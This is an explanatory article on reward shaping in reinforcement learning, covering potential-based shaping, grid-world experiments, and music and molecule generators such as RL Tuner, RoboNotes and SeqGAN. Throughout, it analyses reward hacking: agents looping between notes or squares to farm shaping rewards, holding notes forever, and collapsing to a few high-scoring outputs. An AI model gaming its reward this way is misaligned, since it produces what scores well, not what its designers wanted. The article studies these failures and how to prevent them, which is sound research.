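Because a melody agent's state is the whole melody so far, the agent never returns to an earlier state. A check for cycles with a net gain in extra reward would therefore find none and pass every possible reward.

Any per-note reward can be written as a change in potential. With γ = 1, the potential of an unfinished melody can be defined as the points it has earned so far. The reward for the next note is then the new total minus the old one, which is the formula for F. If γ is below 1, the potential after a reward r is (Φ(s) + r)/γ, where Φ(s) is the potential before it. So the rule that gives 3 points for each leap between C and G has the potential-based form, even though it makes the agent alternate between two notes.

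The rule doesn't set the potential to 0 at the end of a melody, so the total extra reward after telescoping equals the final potential. This is 45 for the alternating 16-note melody and 31 for the varied one.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example in which a terminal potential changes the best policy. An agent chooses between two actions, each of which ends the episode. The first earns 0 and leads to a state with a potential of 1,000, and the second earns 100 and leads to a state with a potential of 10. Leaving out the starting potential, which is the same for both, the agent receives 1,000γ for the first action and 100 + 10γ for the second. It therefore wrongly prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

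Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward on the last move, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the end can have the same unequal potentials. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops solves it, as long as this includes episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. A state where one episode stops can still have its usual potential in an episode that continues past it.

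For the melody agent, this means giving back the running total with the last note. Before that note, the alternating melody has 42 points and the varied one has 28. Moving to a potential of 0 costs the agent 42 or 28, so both melodies end up with no extra reward at all. Any preference between them must then come from another reward, such as a terminal reward of one point for each distinct move, with the leaps still worth 3:

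| Reward | Alternating melody | Varied melody |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward for distinct moves | 6 | 13 |
| The same, plus per-note points that the agent keeps | 51 | 44 |
| The same, plus per-note points that the agent gives back at the end | 6 | 13 |

The middle row shows an ordinary running total. The per-note points were meant only as guidance, but they outweigh the terminal reward and reverse the order. Subtracting them at the end restores the original order. The per-note rewards can still encourage leaps early in training, before the agent has learned about the deduction.

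Suppose instead that the potential depends only on the last note, with C at 0 and G at 3. With γ = 1, moving from C to G earns 3 points and moving back loses 3. No potential of this kind can reward the leap in both directions, so under the best-cycle argument the agent no longer has a reason to alternate. If the designer forgets to set the terminal potential to 0, the agent gains at most 3 points by ending on G, however long the melody is. The same mistake is more serious with a running total, which can grow with every note.

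### Choosing a potential that helps

The theorem doesn't specify which potential to use. The agent would learn most easily if each state's potential were the highest expected return obtainable from that state, because the agent would have no long-term values left to learn. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice designers use an estimate. Some rewards for language models' reasoning steps similarly use changes in expected accuracy.

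Ng and colleagues proposed potentials based on distance to a goal and on subgoals. In one of their tests, as Klassen describes it, an agent crosses a grid and must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rises with each flag. The state records which flags the agent has collected, so the agent can't gain by visiting the same flag again. The toy melody agent needed a similar record of its moves.

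A similar conversion can work for rewards that encourage exploration. Designers sometimes reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which can distract it from the task. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) convert such rewards into a potential-based form that preserves the optimal policies. In two sets of small grid tasks, this kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

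A poor potential can still slow the agent down. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) studied agents that keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. For these agents, shaping with Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates for every action in state s. Given the same experiences, both versions make the same updates, and they behave identically under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions.

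Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that if an agent's initial estimates are too low, the time it needs to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are too high and the result of each action is certain, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying actions it still overestimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective, which is consistent with these results.

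### What happens when an agent has to learn

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested shaping in two small grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. A wall with a single opening crosses the grid in one task, and a line of lava with a single opening crosses it in the other. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no task reward. The agent has 324 steps to reach the goal and earns a little more for getting there sooner. It has no memory and sees only a 7×7 or 5×5 patch of the grid around it.

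They trained the agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, at γ = 0.99, and changed only the reward. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and another used the length of the shortest path through the opening. For comparison, some agents received a bonus for getting closer in a straight line but no penalty for moving away, which is the mistake Randløv and Alstrøm made with the bicycle.

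The experiment had 160 runs of three million steps each, with ten runs for each combination of reward, task and view. The table gives the average area under the success curve, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the agent learns faster or succeeds more often.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Progress-only bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
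| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |

None of the 20 agents with the progress-only bonus learned either task. When they always chose the action they rated highest, they looped in almost every episode. Moving back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. Repeated forever, this is worth about 2.0 after discounting, roughly as much as reaching the goal. Episodes that ran out of time collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in undiscounted bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 when the agent received the same distance information as a potential. This is good evidence that the agents failed because the bonus didn't penalize moving away from the goal.

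The straight-line potential was safe in theory, but it never clearly beat having no shaping, and it did worse in the wall task with the smaller view. The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where the agent's main difficulty was finding the opening. In the wall task with the larger view, agents already did well without shaping, so there was little room for improvement.

Shaping also caused more episodes to end in lava early in training. With the larger view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, compared with 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%.

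The terminal condition explains how this can happen. Both potentials are negative distances, so they rise towards 0 at the goal. But lava also ends the episode, so its potential must be 0 too. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore brings an immediate extra reward of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal brings about 0.12. Over a whole episode, reaching the goal earns the same discounted extra reward as dying, plus the reward for the task, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this.

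The melody agent that gives back its running total would face the opposite problem. Its last note brings a large penalty whatever the note is. If the agent chose the melody's length, that penalty could discourage it from finishing until it learned that the earlier points were only temporary.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar didn't set the potential to 0 when an episode ran out of time, although Grześ requires it. This makes little difference over 324 steps at γ = 0.99, because discounting reduces the leftover potential to about 4% of its value. After the 15 moves of a short melody at the same γ, about 86% would remain, so a designer couldn't rely on discounting to remove it.

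In the wall task with the smaller view, the average for the shortest-path potential is low mostly because three of the ten agents never learned. They moved in loops, even though the reward had the correct potential-based form. One possible cause is that a negative potential with γ below 1 gives the agent a small positive reward at every step, even if it stands still. This doesn't affect the discounted total over the episode, but PPO also uses rewards over shorter stretches and rescales them during training. In the failed runs, the undiscounted reward totaled 2.51 to 2.77 in episodes that timed out and 2.11 to 2.14 in those that reached the goal.

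To test this explanation, the researchers added 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states, which turned the small reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, whereas all ten had learned without shaping, so the per-step reward can't be the whole explanation. The cause remains unknown. The researchers did only ten runs of each kind, with a single set of training settings, so it is hard to say how often such failures would occur elsewhere. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a designer has to check whether the guarantee still holds when rewards are rescaled or when shaping rewards change during training.

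## RL Tuner, Sequence Tutor and RoboNotes, which score every note

In the music systems described here, a melody agent keeps its per-note points, whereas under potential-based shaping it has to give them back at the end. The best known of these systems is RL Tuner. In *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a neural network that already wrote melodies and rewarded it, note by note, for following rules of music theory. A 2017 version called Sequence Tutor also generated molecules. *RoboNotes*, a later student project by Li and Moharir, used similar rules to train agents that had learned no music beforehand. RL Tuner and RoboNotes both had trouble with repetition, though the reward was not always the cause.

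### Repetition learned from data

RL Tuner starts from the Note RNN, a network that Jaques and colleagues trained on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next event, one sixteenth note at a time. The 38 possible events are 36 pitches, "note off", which begins a rest, and "no event", which continues the current note or rest. The network predicted 92% of events correctly on melodies held back from training. But when it composed on its own, 63.3% of its notes belonged to a run of excessively repeated notes.

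The repetition probably came from likelihood training. It wasn't reward hacking, because the network had never received a reward. Likelihood training adjusts the network to give each event in a real melody as high a probability as possible, given the real events before it. A note that has just sounded three times in a row often sounds a fourth time, so the network learns to predict another repeat. In a real melody, the composer eventually ends the run. But when the network composes, it predicts from its own output, so each repeat makes the next one more likely.

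If the chance of another repeat stays at 50%, the chance of five more in a row is about 3%. If the chance of another repeat instead climbs from 50% to 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% as the run grows, the chance of five more is about 24%, and by then the run is very unlikely to end at the next step.

This pattern also appears in *Tuning RNN-based musical composers for specific compositional styles using Deep Q-Learning* (de Mira, 2018), a thesis that extends RL Tuner to the Xota, a folk dance from Galicia in Spain. A network trained only on Xotas rarely began to repeat itself, but once it did, it looped on one note. Between 2% and 5% of its notes were excessive repeats. For a network that Magenta had trained on thousands of pieces of many kinds, the figure was about 22%, and further training on Xotas reduced it to almost 10%. The amount of repetition therefore depends heavily on the training data,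 although de Mira didn't test whether feedback from the network's own output caused the repetition.

### A reward for every note

RL Tuner gives the agent this reward for adding note a to melody s:

r(s, a) = log p(a|s) + r_T(s, a) / c

Here p(a|s) is the probability that a frozen copy of the Note RNN gives to the note. Its logarithm is 0 for a probability of 1, about −0.7 for 0.5 and about −6.9 for 0.001. The second term, r_T, is the total reward from the music rules, and c sets their weight. Jaques and colleagues preferred the melodies they got with c = 0.5, which doubles every rule's reward.

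They based the rules on a textbook of eighteenth-century counterpoint. The melody should stay in one key, begin on the key's home note (the tonic) and return to it near the end. It should move mostly by small steps, avoid leaps of more than an octave, and follow a large leap with movement in the opposite direction. Its highest and lowest notes should each occur only once. The agent also earns points for playing a motif, defined as a bar with at least three different notes, and for repeating one.

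Two rules discourage repetition. The agent loses 100 points each time it repeats a note too many times. *Automated composition of Galician Xota*, which builds on the same code, gives the limits as four notes in a row, six if either rests or held notes come between them, and eight if both do. The agent also loses points if the melody's autocorrelation is above 0.15. Autocorrelation measures how closely a melody matches a copy of itself shifted by a few steps, and a perfect match scores 1.

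Every melody has the same length, so the agent can't collect more reward by delaying the ending, as the toy agent did when its reward per note was above the stopping threshold. It also gives little weight to distant rewards, because Jaques and colleagues set γ to 0.5. A 100-point penalty four steps away still counts as 6.25 points, but a reward one bar (16 steps) away keeps only 1/65,536 of its value.

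This may explain why one of the rules failed. The agent gets 3 points at the end of the melody for unique highest and lowest notes, yet in the basic version of RL Tuner, training lowered the share of melodies with a unique highest note from 64.7% to 56.4%. Jaques and colleagues suggest the reward was too small. But one bar before the end, the discount factor reduces those 3 points to about 0.00005, so even a reward of 100 would have hardly affected the notes of the previous bar.

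### Where the KL penalty comes from

Jaques and colleagues included log p so that the agent wouldn't just learn an easy melody that exploits the rules. The term is part of a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the agent's choice probabilities move away from those of a reference model trained on data, here the Note RNN.

To derive the penalty, let p(τ) be the probability that the Note RNN writes a whole melody τ, and r(τ) the melody's total score under the rules. Give each melody the weight p(τ)e^(r(τ)/c), which is higher for melodies that are more plausible or score better. If the agent writes τ with probability q(τ), then

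log Σ p(τ)e^(r(τ)/c) ≥ E_q[r(τ)/c + log p(τ) − log q(τ)]

This holds because multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(τ) turns the sum into an average over the agent's melodies, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The left side doesn't depend on the agent, and the two sides are equal when q(τ) is proportional to the weights. Raising the right side therefore moves the agent towards melodies that are both plausible and well rewarded.

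A melody's probability is the product of the probabilities of its notes, so its logarithm is a sum over notes. The right side becomes

E_π[Σ (r_T(s, a)/c − KL(π‖p))]

where the sum runs over the notes and

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a|s)[log π(a|s) − log p(a|s)]

adds up over the possible next notes. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the agent and the Note RNN give every note the same probability. It grows when the agent favours notes that the Note RNN considers unlikely.

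For a single choice, with no later notes to consider, the best policy is proportional to p(a|s)e^(r_T/c). At c = 0.5, a reward of 3 points multiplies a note's odds by e⁶, or about 400, so a note with a probability of one in a million would remain very unlikely. A penalty of 100 points multiplies the odds by e⁻²⁰⁰, which rules out an excessive repeat however likely it is under the Note RNN. The KL penalty restrains the agent only when the rewards are modest. It also does nothing to correct the reference model's faults, since a repeat that is likely under the Note RNN incurs very little penalty.

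The negative of the KL divergence equals the average of log p plus the *entropy* of the agent's policy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. RL Tuner includes log p in its reward, but its basic version leaves out the entropy. That version uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return from each possible next note and the agent picks the note with the highest estimate. Two other versions, Ψ-learning and G-learning, use the full KL penalty.

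The missing entropy term matters most when there are no rules. The agent then maximizes the full objective by copying the Note RNN's probabilities exactly, but maximizes log p alone by always following the most probable path. De Mira tried log p alone by setting all the music rewards to 0 in the Q-learning version. The most probable event is usually "no event", and the agent chose it almost everywhere, producing notes and rests that sometimes lasted more than 16 steps.

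A nearly certain event has a log p close to 0, the highest possible value, so holding a note forever is the best cycle under this reward. The agent did hack this reward. It started from a network that tended to hold and repeat notes, and rewarding it for probable events made that tendency much worse.

### What the tuned networks wrote

Jaques and colleagues generated 100,000 melodies with each version. The table gives some of their measurements. The signs of the autocorrelations come from Magenta's account of the project.

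| Measurement | Note RNN (untuned) | Q version | Ψ version | G version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of notes in excessively long runs | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Autocorrelation, one step | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
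| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The 100-point penalty almost eliminated excessive repetition in all three versions. In the Q and Ψ versions, most of the other measurements also improved. The G version still produced runs of repeated notes, but they nearly always stayed within the limits. Its autocorrelation rose to 0.55, far above the 0.15 at which the other penalty begins, and more than a quarter of its notes were out of key.

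Jaques and colleagues think the G version still repeats notes because its policy directly multiplies in the Note RNN's probabilities when choosing notes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Ψ version learns log p plus what the G version learns. If both learned perfectly, they would choose notes with the same probabilities. Something must have gone wrong in the G version's learning, but the experiment doesn't show what.

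The rules also allow at least one loop that none of the versions seems to have found. Suppose the agent repeats C D E F in sixteenth notes. No note sounds twice in a row. If the shifts are one, two and three events, as *Automated composition of Galician Xota* describes them, the autocorrelations are about −0.15, −0.69 and −0.15, so the agent avoids the autocorrelation penalty too. According to de Mira, the code defines a motif as eight events with at least three different pitches. Once the pattern has repeated a few times, every new note completes a motif that the agent has already played and earns both motif rewards.

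That repeated-motif reward barely affected the agents, at 0.11% of notes or less. To earn it, an agent must write a motif and then happen to repeat it exactly, and at γ = 0.5 a reward eight steps away counts for only 1/256 of its value. This heavy discounting kept the agents from learning to bring back a theme, and it probably also kept them from finding the loop.

It isn't clear how much log p helped. Jaques and colleagues also trained an agent on the rules alone. The Note RNN gave that agent's notes a typical probability of about 0.026, close to the 1 in 38 expected from chance, whereas the three RL Tuner versions stayed closer to the data. But the paper reports no repetition figures for the rules-only agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether it exploited the rules more than the others did.

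In a listening study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of melodies and gave 192 ratings. They significantly preferred all three versions of RL Tuner to the Note RNN, and the Q and Ψ versions to G. The Note RNN was easy to beat, since most of its notes belonged to excessive repeats. The study didn't include the rules-only agent, so the ratings don't show whether listeners valued what the network learned from data.

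### The same risk with molecules

A reward for writing molecules could also favour repetition. Suppose a network like Sequence Tutor writes each molecule as a string of letters, with C for carbon and N for nitrogen, and earns a reward whenever the string describes a real molecule.

Chemists leave most hydrogen atoms out of this notation, so "N" means ammonia and "CCCCC" means pentane, a chain of five carbon atoms. Both are real molecules that a network could write with little risk of a mistake, so they would be an easy way to earn the reward, but they would be useless to someone looking for new drugs. The reward in this example already comes at the end of the string, so the designer would have to change what it measures.

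### RoboNotes

Li and Moharir trained agents to write pieces of 20 beats, using the same 38 events as RL Tuner. The main agents had no model of existing music to learn from or stay close to. At every beat they received the sum of five terms:

| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Key | 5 for a note in the key set by the first note, and 10 for ending on the tonic |
| Octave | −1 for a jump of more than an octave |
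| Repeats | −k for the kth repeat in a row |
| Empty beats | −2k for the kth empty beat in a row, and −100 if the first beat is empty |
| Diversity | 5 if the entropy of the notes is more than half the maximum possible |

Before the fifth term was added, the agents kept writing repeated notes and empty beats, even though the penalties for both grew with the length of the run. Li and Moharir describe this as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the agents' behaviour didn't raise their reward, though a larger change would have. They don't explain how it arose.

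The size of the rewards may explain the repeated notes. An agent that repeats a note in the key earns 5 − 1 = 4 points for the first repeat and 3 for the second. An untrained agent that picks its next event at random earns at most 5 × 21/38, or about 2.8 points on average, because 21 of the 38 events are pitches in the key. Until the agent has learned which notes belong to the key, repeating one of them once or twice therefore earns more than picking a new note at random. This doesn't explain the empty beats, which never earn anything under the reward terms as described.

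Without the diversity term, the toy agent's melody, C G C G, would also earn 5 points per beat, the most any melody can average excluding the bonus at the end. Both notes are in the key, and the agent never plays the same note twice in a row, leaves a beat empty or jumps more than an octave.

The diversity term rules this loop out but allows longer ones, because entropy depends only on how often each note occurs, not on the order. Two notes used equally often have an entropy of 1 bit. If the maximum means 20 different notes in 20 beats, half of it is about 2.2 bits, which an agent can exceed by repeating C D E F G four times. If it means an even spread over all 38 events, half is about 2.6 bits, and repeating the seven notes of the scale still exceeds that.

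Li and Moharir trained agents with several methods. The cross-entropy method (CEM) generates many attempts and trains on the best ones. They also used PPO, the algorithm Khabibullaev and Dandekar used in their grid worlds. Two other methods, behaviour cloning (BC) and GAIL, imitated sequences from 10,986 classical pieces and didn't use the five terms in training. BC learns to predict the next note. In GAIL, a second network learns to distinguish real sequences from generated ones, and the agent earns reward when that network classifies its sequences as real.

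| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| CEM | 100.9 |
| PPO | 97.94 |
| Deep Q-learning | 86.35 |
| GAIL | 62 |
| BC | 58.5 |
| Random notes | 49.5 |

Li and Moharir thought the two imitation methods sounded best. Their pieces had the fewest repeated notes and were more consistent, even though their scores were much closer to those of random notes than to CEM's. The score was still somewhat informative, since the CEM, PPO and Q-learning pieces sounded much more like music than the random ones, but it was a poor guide to which of the trained agents composed best.

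This is the judgement of two listeners who knew which method had produced each piece, so it isn't strong evidence about musical quality. It is still a counterexample to the idea that learning from data always leads to heavy repetition. The Note RNN's music was far more repetitive than RL Tuner's, but in RoboNotes the imitation agents' music was less repetitive than that of the agents trained on rules. The systems differed in data, networks and length of pieces, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

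### What the penalties missed

A penalty on short patterns leaves some other cycle as the best one, which is why the toy agent moved from C G C G to a slightly longer loop. De Mira's main experiment, which combined most of RL Tuner's rules with new rules for the Xota, shows the effect in practice. Excessive repeats fell from 19.71% of notes to 0.001% in the first kind of section, but the average size of the one-step autocorrelation rose from 0.18 to 0.33 over the same training, despite the penalty for it. In the second kind of section, which has longer notes, it reached 0.45.

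These higher figures don't necessarily mean the music sounded repetitive. De Mira points out that long notes increase the autocorrelation because they fill much of the melody with the code for "no event", and didn't find the result a problem when listening. Other pieces were repetitive in ways that neither penalty caught. In one, the notes were too far apart for the autocorrelation rule to apply, and no note occurred often enough in a row to break the other rule. Some networks that had fitted the Xotas very closely before reward training wrote whole pieces around two or three notes, yet their statistics looked adequate.

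*Automated composition of Galician Xota* tested the rules by having a musicologist trained in Galician folk music listen to five pieces from each of twelve systems. The musicologist rated their melody, rhythm, structure and style from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

| Network's training data | No rules | RL Tuner's rules | Xota rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of music | 1.40 | 1.45 | 2.05 | 2.10 |
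| Xotas | 1.15 | 1.55 | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| Many kinds, then Xotas | 1.90 | 1.70 | 3.20 | 1.95 |

RL Tuner's rules improved the ratings for structure with all three networks. But with the network trained on both kinds of data, they lowered the ratings for melody and rhythm, both from 2.8 to 1.4. Adding them to the Xota rules lowered that network's overall rating by more than a point, even though it followed the Xota rules more closely with both sets than with the Xota rules alone. The researchers suspect that RL Tuner's rules were too strict and made the network forget patterns it had learned from real music. One musicologist rating five pieces per system is too little evidence to settle this, and the musicologist was judging the pieces as Xotas, which RL Tuner's rules were not designed to produce.

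Penalties can also discourage repetition that the music needs. In a typical Xota, the last four bars of a verse repeat the first four at a different pitch, with small changes. De Mira considered rewarding this, but the agent would struggle to learn which notes had earned a reward given at the end of the section, while a reward for each note would encourage the repetition that the other rules were meant to prevent. De Mira dropped the rule, and also decided against relaxing the repetition penalty for long notes, even though real Xotas repeat them. After the musicologist rated the pieces, *Automated composition of Galician Xota* concluded that its best pieces lacked recurring motifs, and that repeating the opening bars at a new pitch seemed crucial to the style.

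The fear that the agent wouldn't learn from late rewards had some basis. The Xota rules reward a short rest at the start of one kind of section and a longer one at the end of the other. With four of the systems, training increased the share of pieces with the opening rest by more than 70 percentage points. The share with the closing rest increased by less than 10 points with almost every system. The researchers note that there are far more possible melodies by the end of a section than after the first few notes. The closing rest is also harder to produce by chance, because an agent can open with a rest by choosing "no event" four times, while a rest at the end has to begin with "note off".

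### What followed

Other researchers also combined hand-written rules with a model trained on data. *Bach2Bach* (Kotecha, 2018) did this for music in which several notes sound at once. *Tidal MerzA* (Wilson, Fazekas and Wiggins, 2024) used hand-written rewards for live coding, where performers make music by writing code in front of an audience. Its agent chooses a loudness and a pitch range to suit a given emotion, and loses reward in proportion to how far each is from its target.

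Wilson and colleagues report difficulty keeping the agent from exploiting the reward at the expense of the music. They say they dealt with this by also considering whether each action was consistent with the ones before and after it. But their formula compares only the current choice with its target, and they don't describe how the agent exploited the reward, so it's hard to tell whether the remedy worked.

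Li and Moharir concluded that hand-written rules can prevent obvious failures such as repeated notes but are a poor way to teach motifs or harmony. They recommended learning a measure of musical quality from data. *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* (2025) takes this approach for a system that accompanies a live player, using learned reward models to score how well the music fits together.

The KL penalty has outlasted the rules it accompanied. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402*, a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, warns that without such a penalty, training can push a model far from what it originally learned and lead to reward hacking. In one later case, a live accompaniment agent settled on a few safe chords despite the KL penalty.

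## SeqGAN and a counterpoint composer, which score only the finished piece

RL Tuner and RoboNotes reward the agent after every note. SeqGAN, which writes music and text, and RL-Musician, which writes counterpoint, give no reward until the piece is complete. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) scores whole sequences because its scoring network can't judge a fragment reliably. Lysenko treats composition as a search among finished pieces. Neither project gives preventing an agent from collecting the same reward over and over as a reason.

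### How SeqGAN trains its two networks

SeqGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces sequences one token at a time. The discriminator estimates the probability that a finished sequence came from the training data rather than the generator, and that probability is the generator's reward.

Researchers had mostly used GANs for images, where the training method can calculate that a slightly darker pixel would look more real and adjust the generator accordingly. A piano has no key for a slightly different C, so Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. Training proceeds as follows:

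1. The generator learns to predict the next token in real sequences, as the Note RNN did.
2. The discriminator learns to distinguish real sequences from the generator's.
3. The generator writes new sequences, and training makes it more likely to choose tokens that lead to high scores from the discriminator.
4. The discriminator trains again, on fresh output from the generator and an equal number of real sequences.
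5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat.

Yu and colleagues explain that most classifiers work well only on entire sequences. They add that a fragment's quality is not enough to judge it by, because the outcome of the whole sequence matters. They compare this to chess and Go, where players sometimes give up an immediate advantage to win later. They acknowledge that a designer could build a classifier that rewards intermediate steps for some tasks, but they wanted a general method.

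The delayed reward makes pretraining the generator important. When Yu and colleagues cut pretraining short, the discriminator easily classified the generator's output as fake, so almost every choice earned the same low reward. The generator improved slowly and erratically as a result.

### An example with three rollouts

SeqGAN uses *rollouts* to work out which notes deserve credit for the final score. A rollout completes an unfinished sequence by sampling the remaining tokens from the agent's current policy, so that the discriminator can score the completed sequence.

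The fifth note of "Frère Jacques", the second C in a row, was hard to judge without knowing what would follow. Suppose the generator has written C D E C and is equally likely to continue with C or G. The table shows three rollouts for each, with invented scores:

| Fifth note | Completed melody | Score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C D E C C D E C | 0.9 | |
| C | C D E C C E G C | 0.5 | |
| C | C D E C C C C C | 0.1 | 0.5 |
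| G | C D E C G E D C | 0.7 | |
| G | C D E C G A G C | 0.6 | |
| G | C D E C G F E D | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In general, the value of adding note a to melody s is

Q(s, a) = [D(Y₁) + D(Y₂) + … + D(Y_N)] / N

where Y₁ to Y_N are the completed melodies and D is the discriminator's score. The last note needs no rollouts, because the melody is already complete.

Here training makes G more likely and C less likely, although the best melody in the table continues with C. That is reasonable for now, because this generator often spoils the melody after a second C. If it learned to write the nursery song in two of three rollouts and the run of Cs in the third, the average for C would rise to 0.63, above the average for G.

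Averages over so few rollouts are also noisy. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so an average of 16 rollouts has a standard error of at most 0.125. Using 32 rollouts reduces this maximum to 0.088 but doubles the number of completions. With 16, a 32-note melody already requires 496 completions, 16 for each note except the last.

### What SeqGAN achieved on folk tunes

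Yu and colleagues trained SeqGAN on the melodies of 695 folk tunes from the Nottingham dataset. They recorded the pitch every 0.4 seconds as one of 88 piano keys, and each sequence had 32 notes, or about 13 seconds of music.

The SeqGAN paper compared its model with a generator trained only to predict the next note. One measure was BLEU-4, borrowed from machine translation, which is higher when more of the generated runs of up to four notes also occur in real tunes. The other was the mean squared error of the pitch patterns, where lower is better.

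| Training | BLEU-4 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Next-note prediction | 0.9210 | 22.38 |
| SeqGAN | 0.9406 | 20.62 |

Both differences are statistically significant but small. Yu and colleagues report no listening test, but they did ask 70 experts to judge Chinese poems. The experts judged SeqGAN's poems to be written by humans 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the other generator's poems and 60% for real ones.

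A higher BLEU score doesn't necessarily mean a better composer. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) points out that a generator that wrote one good sentence over and over would get a perfect score. So would a generator that kept writing one folk tune.

Caccia and colleagues also criticize SeqGAN's main test on artificial data for rewarding a lack of variety. Yu and colleagues generated the training sequences with a network whose weights they had set at random, then measured how improbable the trained generator's sequences were under that network. SeqGAN scored 8.74, and lower is better. Caccia and colleagues got 4.58 from a generator trained only on next-token prediction, by making it choose the most probable token almost every time. A generator used this way writes nearly the same sequence each time.

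### Diversity collapse

*Diversity collapse* is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few high-scoring patterns, and a terminal reward doesn't prevent it. The generator's expected reward is an average over the melodies it writes, so if the discriminator stayed the same, the generator could maximize its reward by writing the highest-scoring melody every time. Retraining the discriminator helps, because it can learn to recognize a melody that the generator overuses, but in practice this often isn't enough.

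*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) measured the variety of generated image captions. Its Self-BLEU score compares each generated sentence with the generator's other sentences, so a higher score means less variety. For runs of up to four words, SeqGAN scored 0.670 and next-word prediction scored 0.583. Three of the Texygen researchers had also worked on SeqGAN. Caccia and colleagues found that most of the official code for text GANs was prone to extreme collapse. They also compared systems at many levels of diversity, and next-word prediction produced better text than the GANs at all of them. These tests were on text, but they make it doubtful that SeqGAN's small gain on folk tunes shows better composing.

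Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2017), in *Polyphonic Music Generation with Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks*, did see a collapse in music. They trained SeqGAN on Nottingham tunes with both melody and chords, in sequences of 100 tokens. With the original settings, the discriminator rejected everything and the generator diverged. They weakened the discriminator and doubled the rollouts from 16 to 32, which made training more stable, but some generators still ended up playing the same note constantly. They asked 42 people to rate one sequence of each kind from 1 to 5:

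| Sequence | Pleasant | Realistic | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tune | 4.31 | 4.31 | 4.07 |
| SeqGAN, highest BLEU-4 | 3.86 | 3.81 | 3.76 |
| Next-token prediction | 3.02 | 2.93 | 3.07 |
| Random tokens | 2.36 | 2.10 | 2.71 |
| SeqGAN after collapse | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.90 |

Listeners liked the collapsed output less than random tokens. The generator repeated a note, but no repeat earned its own reward, so this wasn't a positive loop. Lee and colleagues describe such collapses as the generator fooling the discriminator with artifacts, which would be reward hacking. But they don't report the discriminator's scores for the collapsed sequences, and they also found the rewards very noisy, so training may have just failed instead. When training worked, SeqGAN's music was less repetitive than music from next-token prediction.

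A fixed score for the whole sequence can cause a similar collapse. *Neural Text Generation* (2018) reports that all the generated text followed a single pattern when BLEU replaced the discriminator as the reward.

*Objective-Reinforced Generative Adversarial Networks (ORGAN) for Sequence Generation Models* (Guimaraes, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, 2017) introduced a system that uses SeqGAN's rollouts but scores each finished sequence with a weighted average of the discriminator's output and a programmed score. One such score, "tonality", counts perfect fifths, the interval from C up to G that the toy agent's designer liked. Diversity is the normalized average number of edits needed to turn one generated melody into another.

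| Reward for the finished melody | Tonality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None (next-note prediction only) | 0.007 | 0.221 |
| Discriminator only | 0.005 | 0.187 |
| Tonality only | 0.478 | 0.100 |
| Tonality and discriminator | 0.372 | 0.268 |

Rewarding tonality alone more than halved the diversity, while adding the discriminator restored it but reduced tonality somewhat. The effect depends on which score is rewarded, since diversity rose to 0.321 when Guimaraes and colleagues rewarded only a high proportion of steps between neighbouring notes. For molecules, rewarding solubility alone favoured strings such as "N" and "CCCCCC", much like the easy molecules Sequence Tutor might have written.

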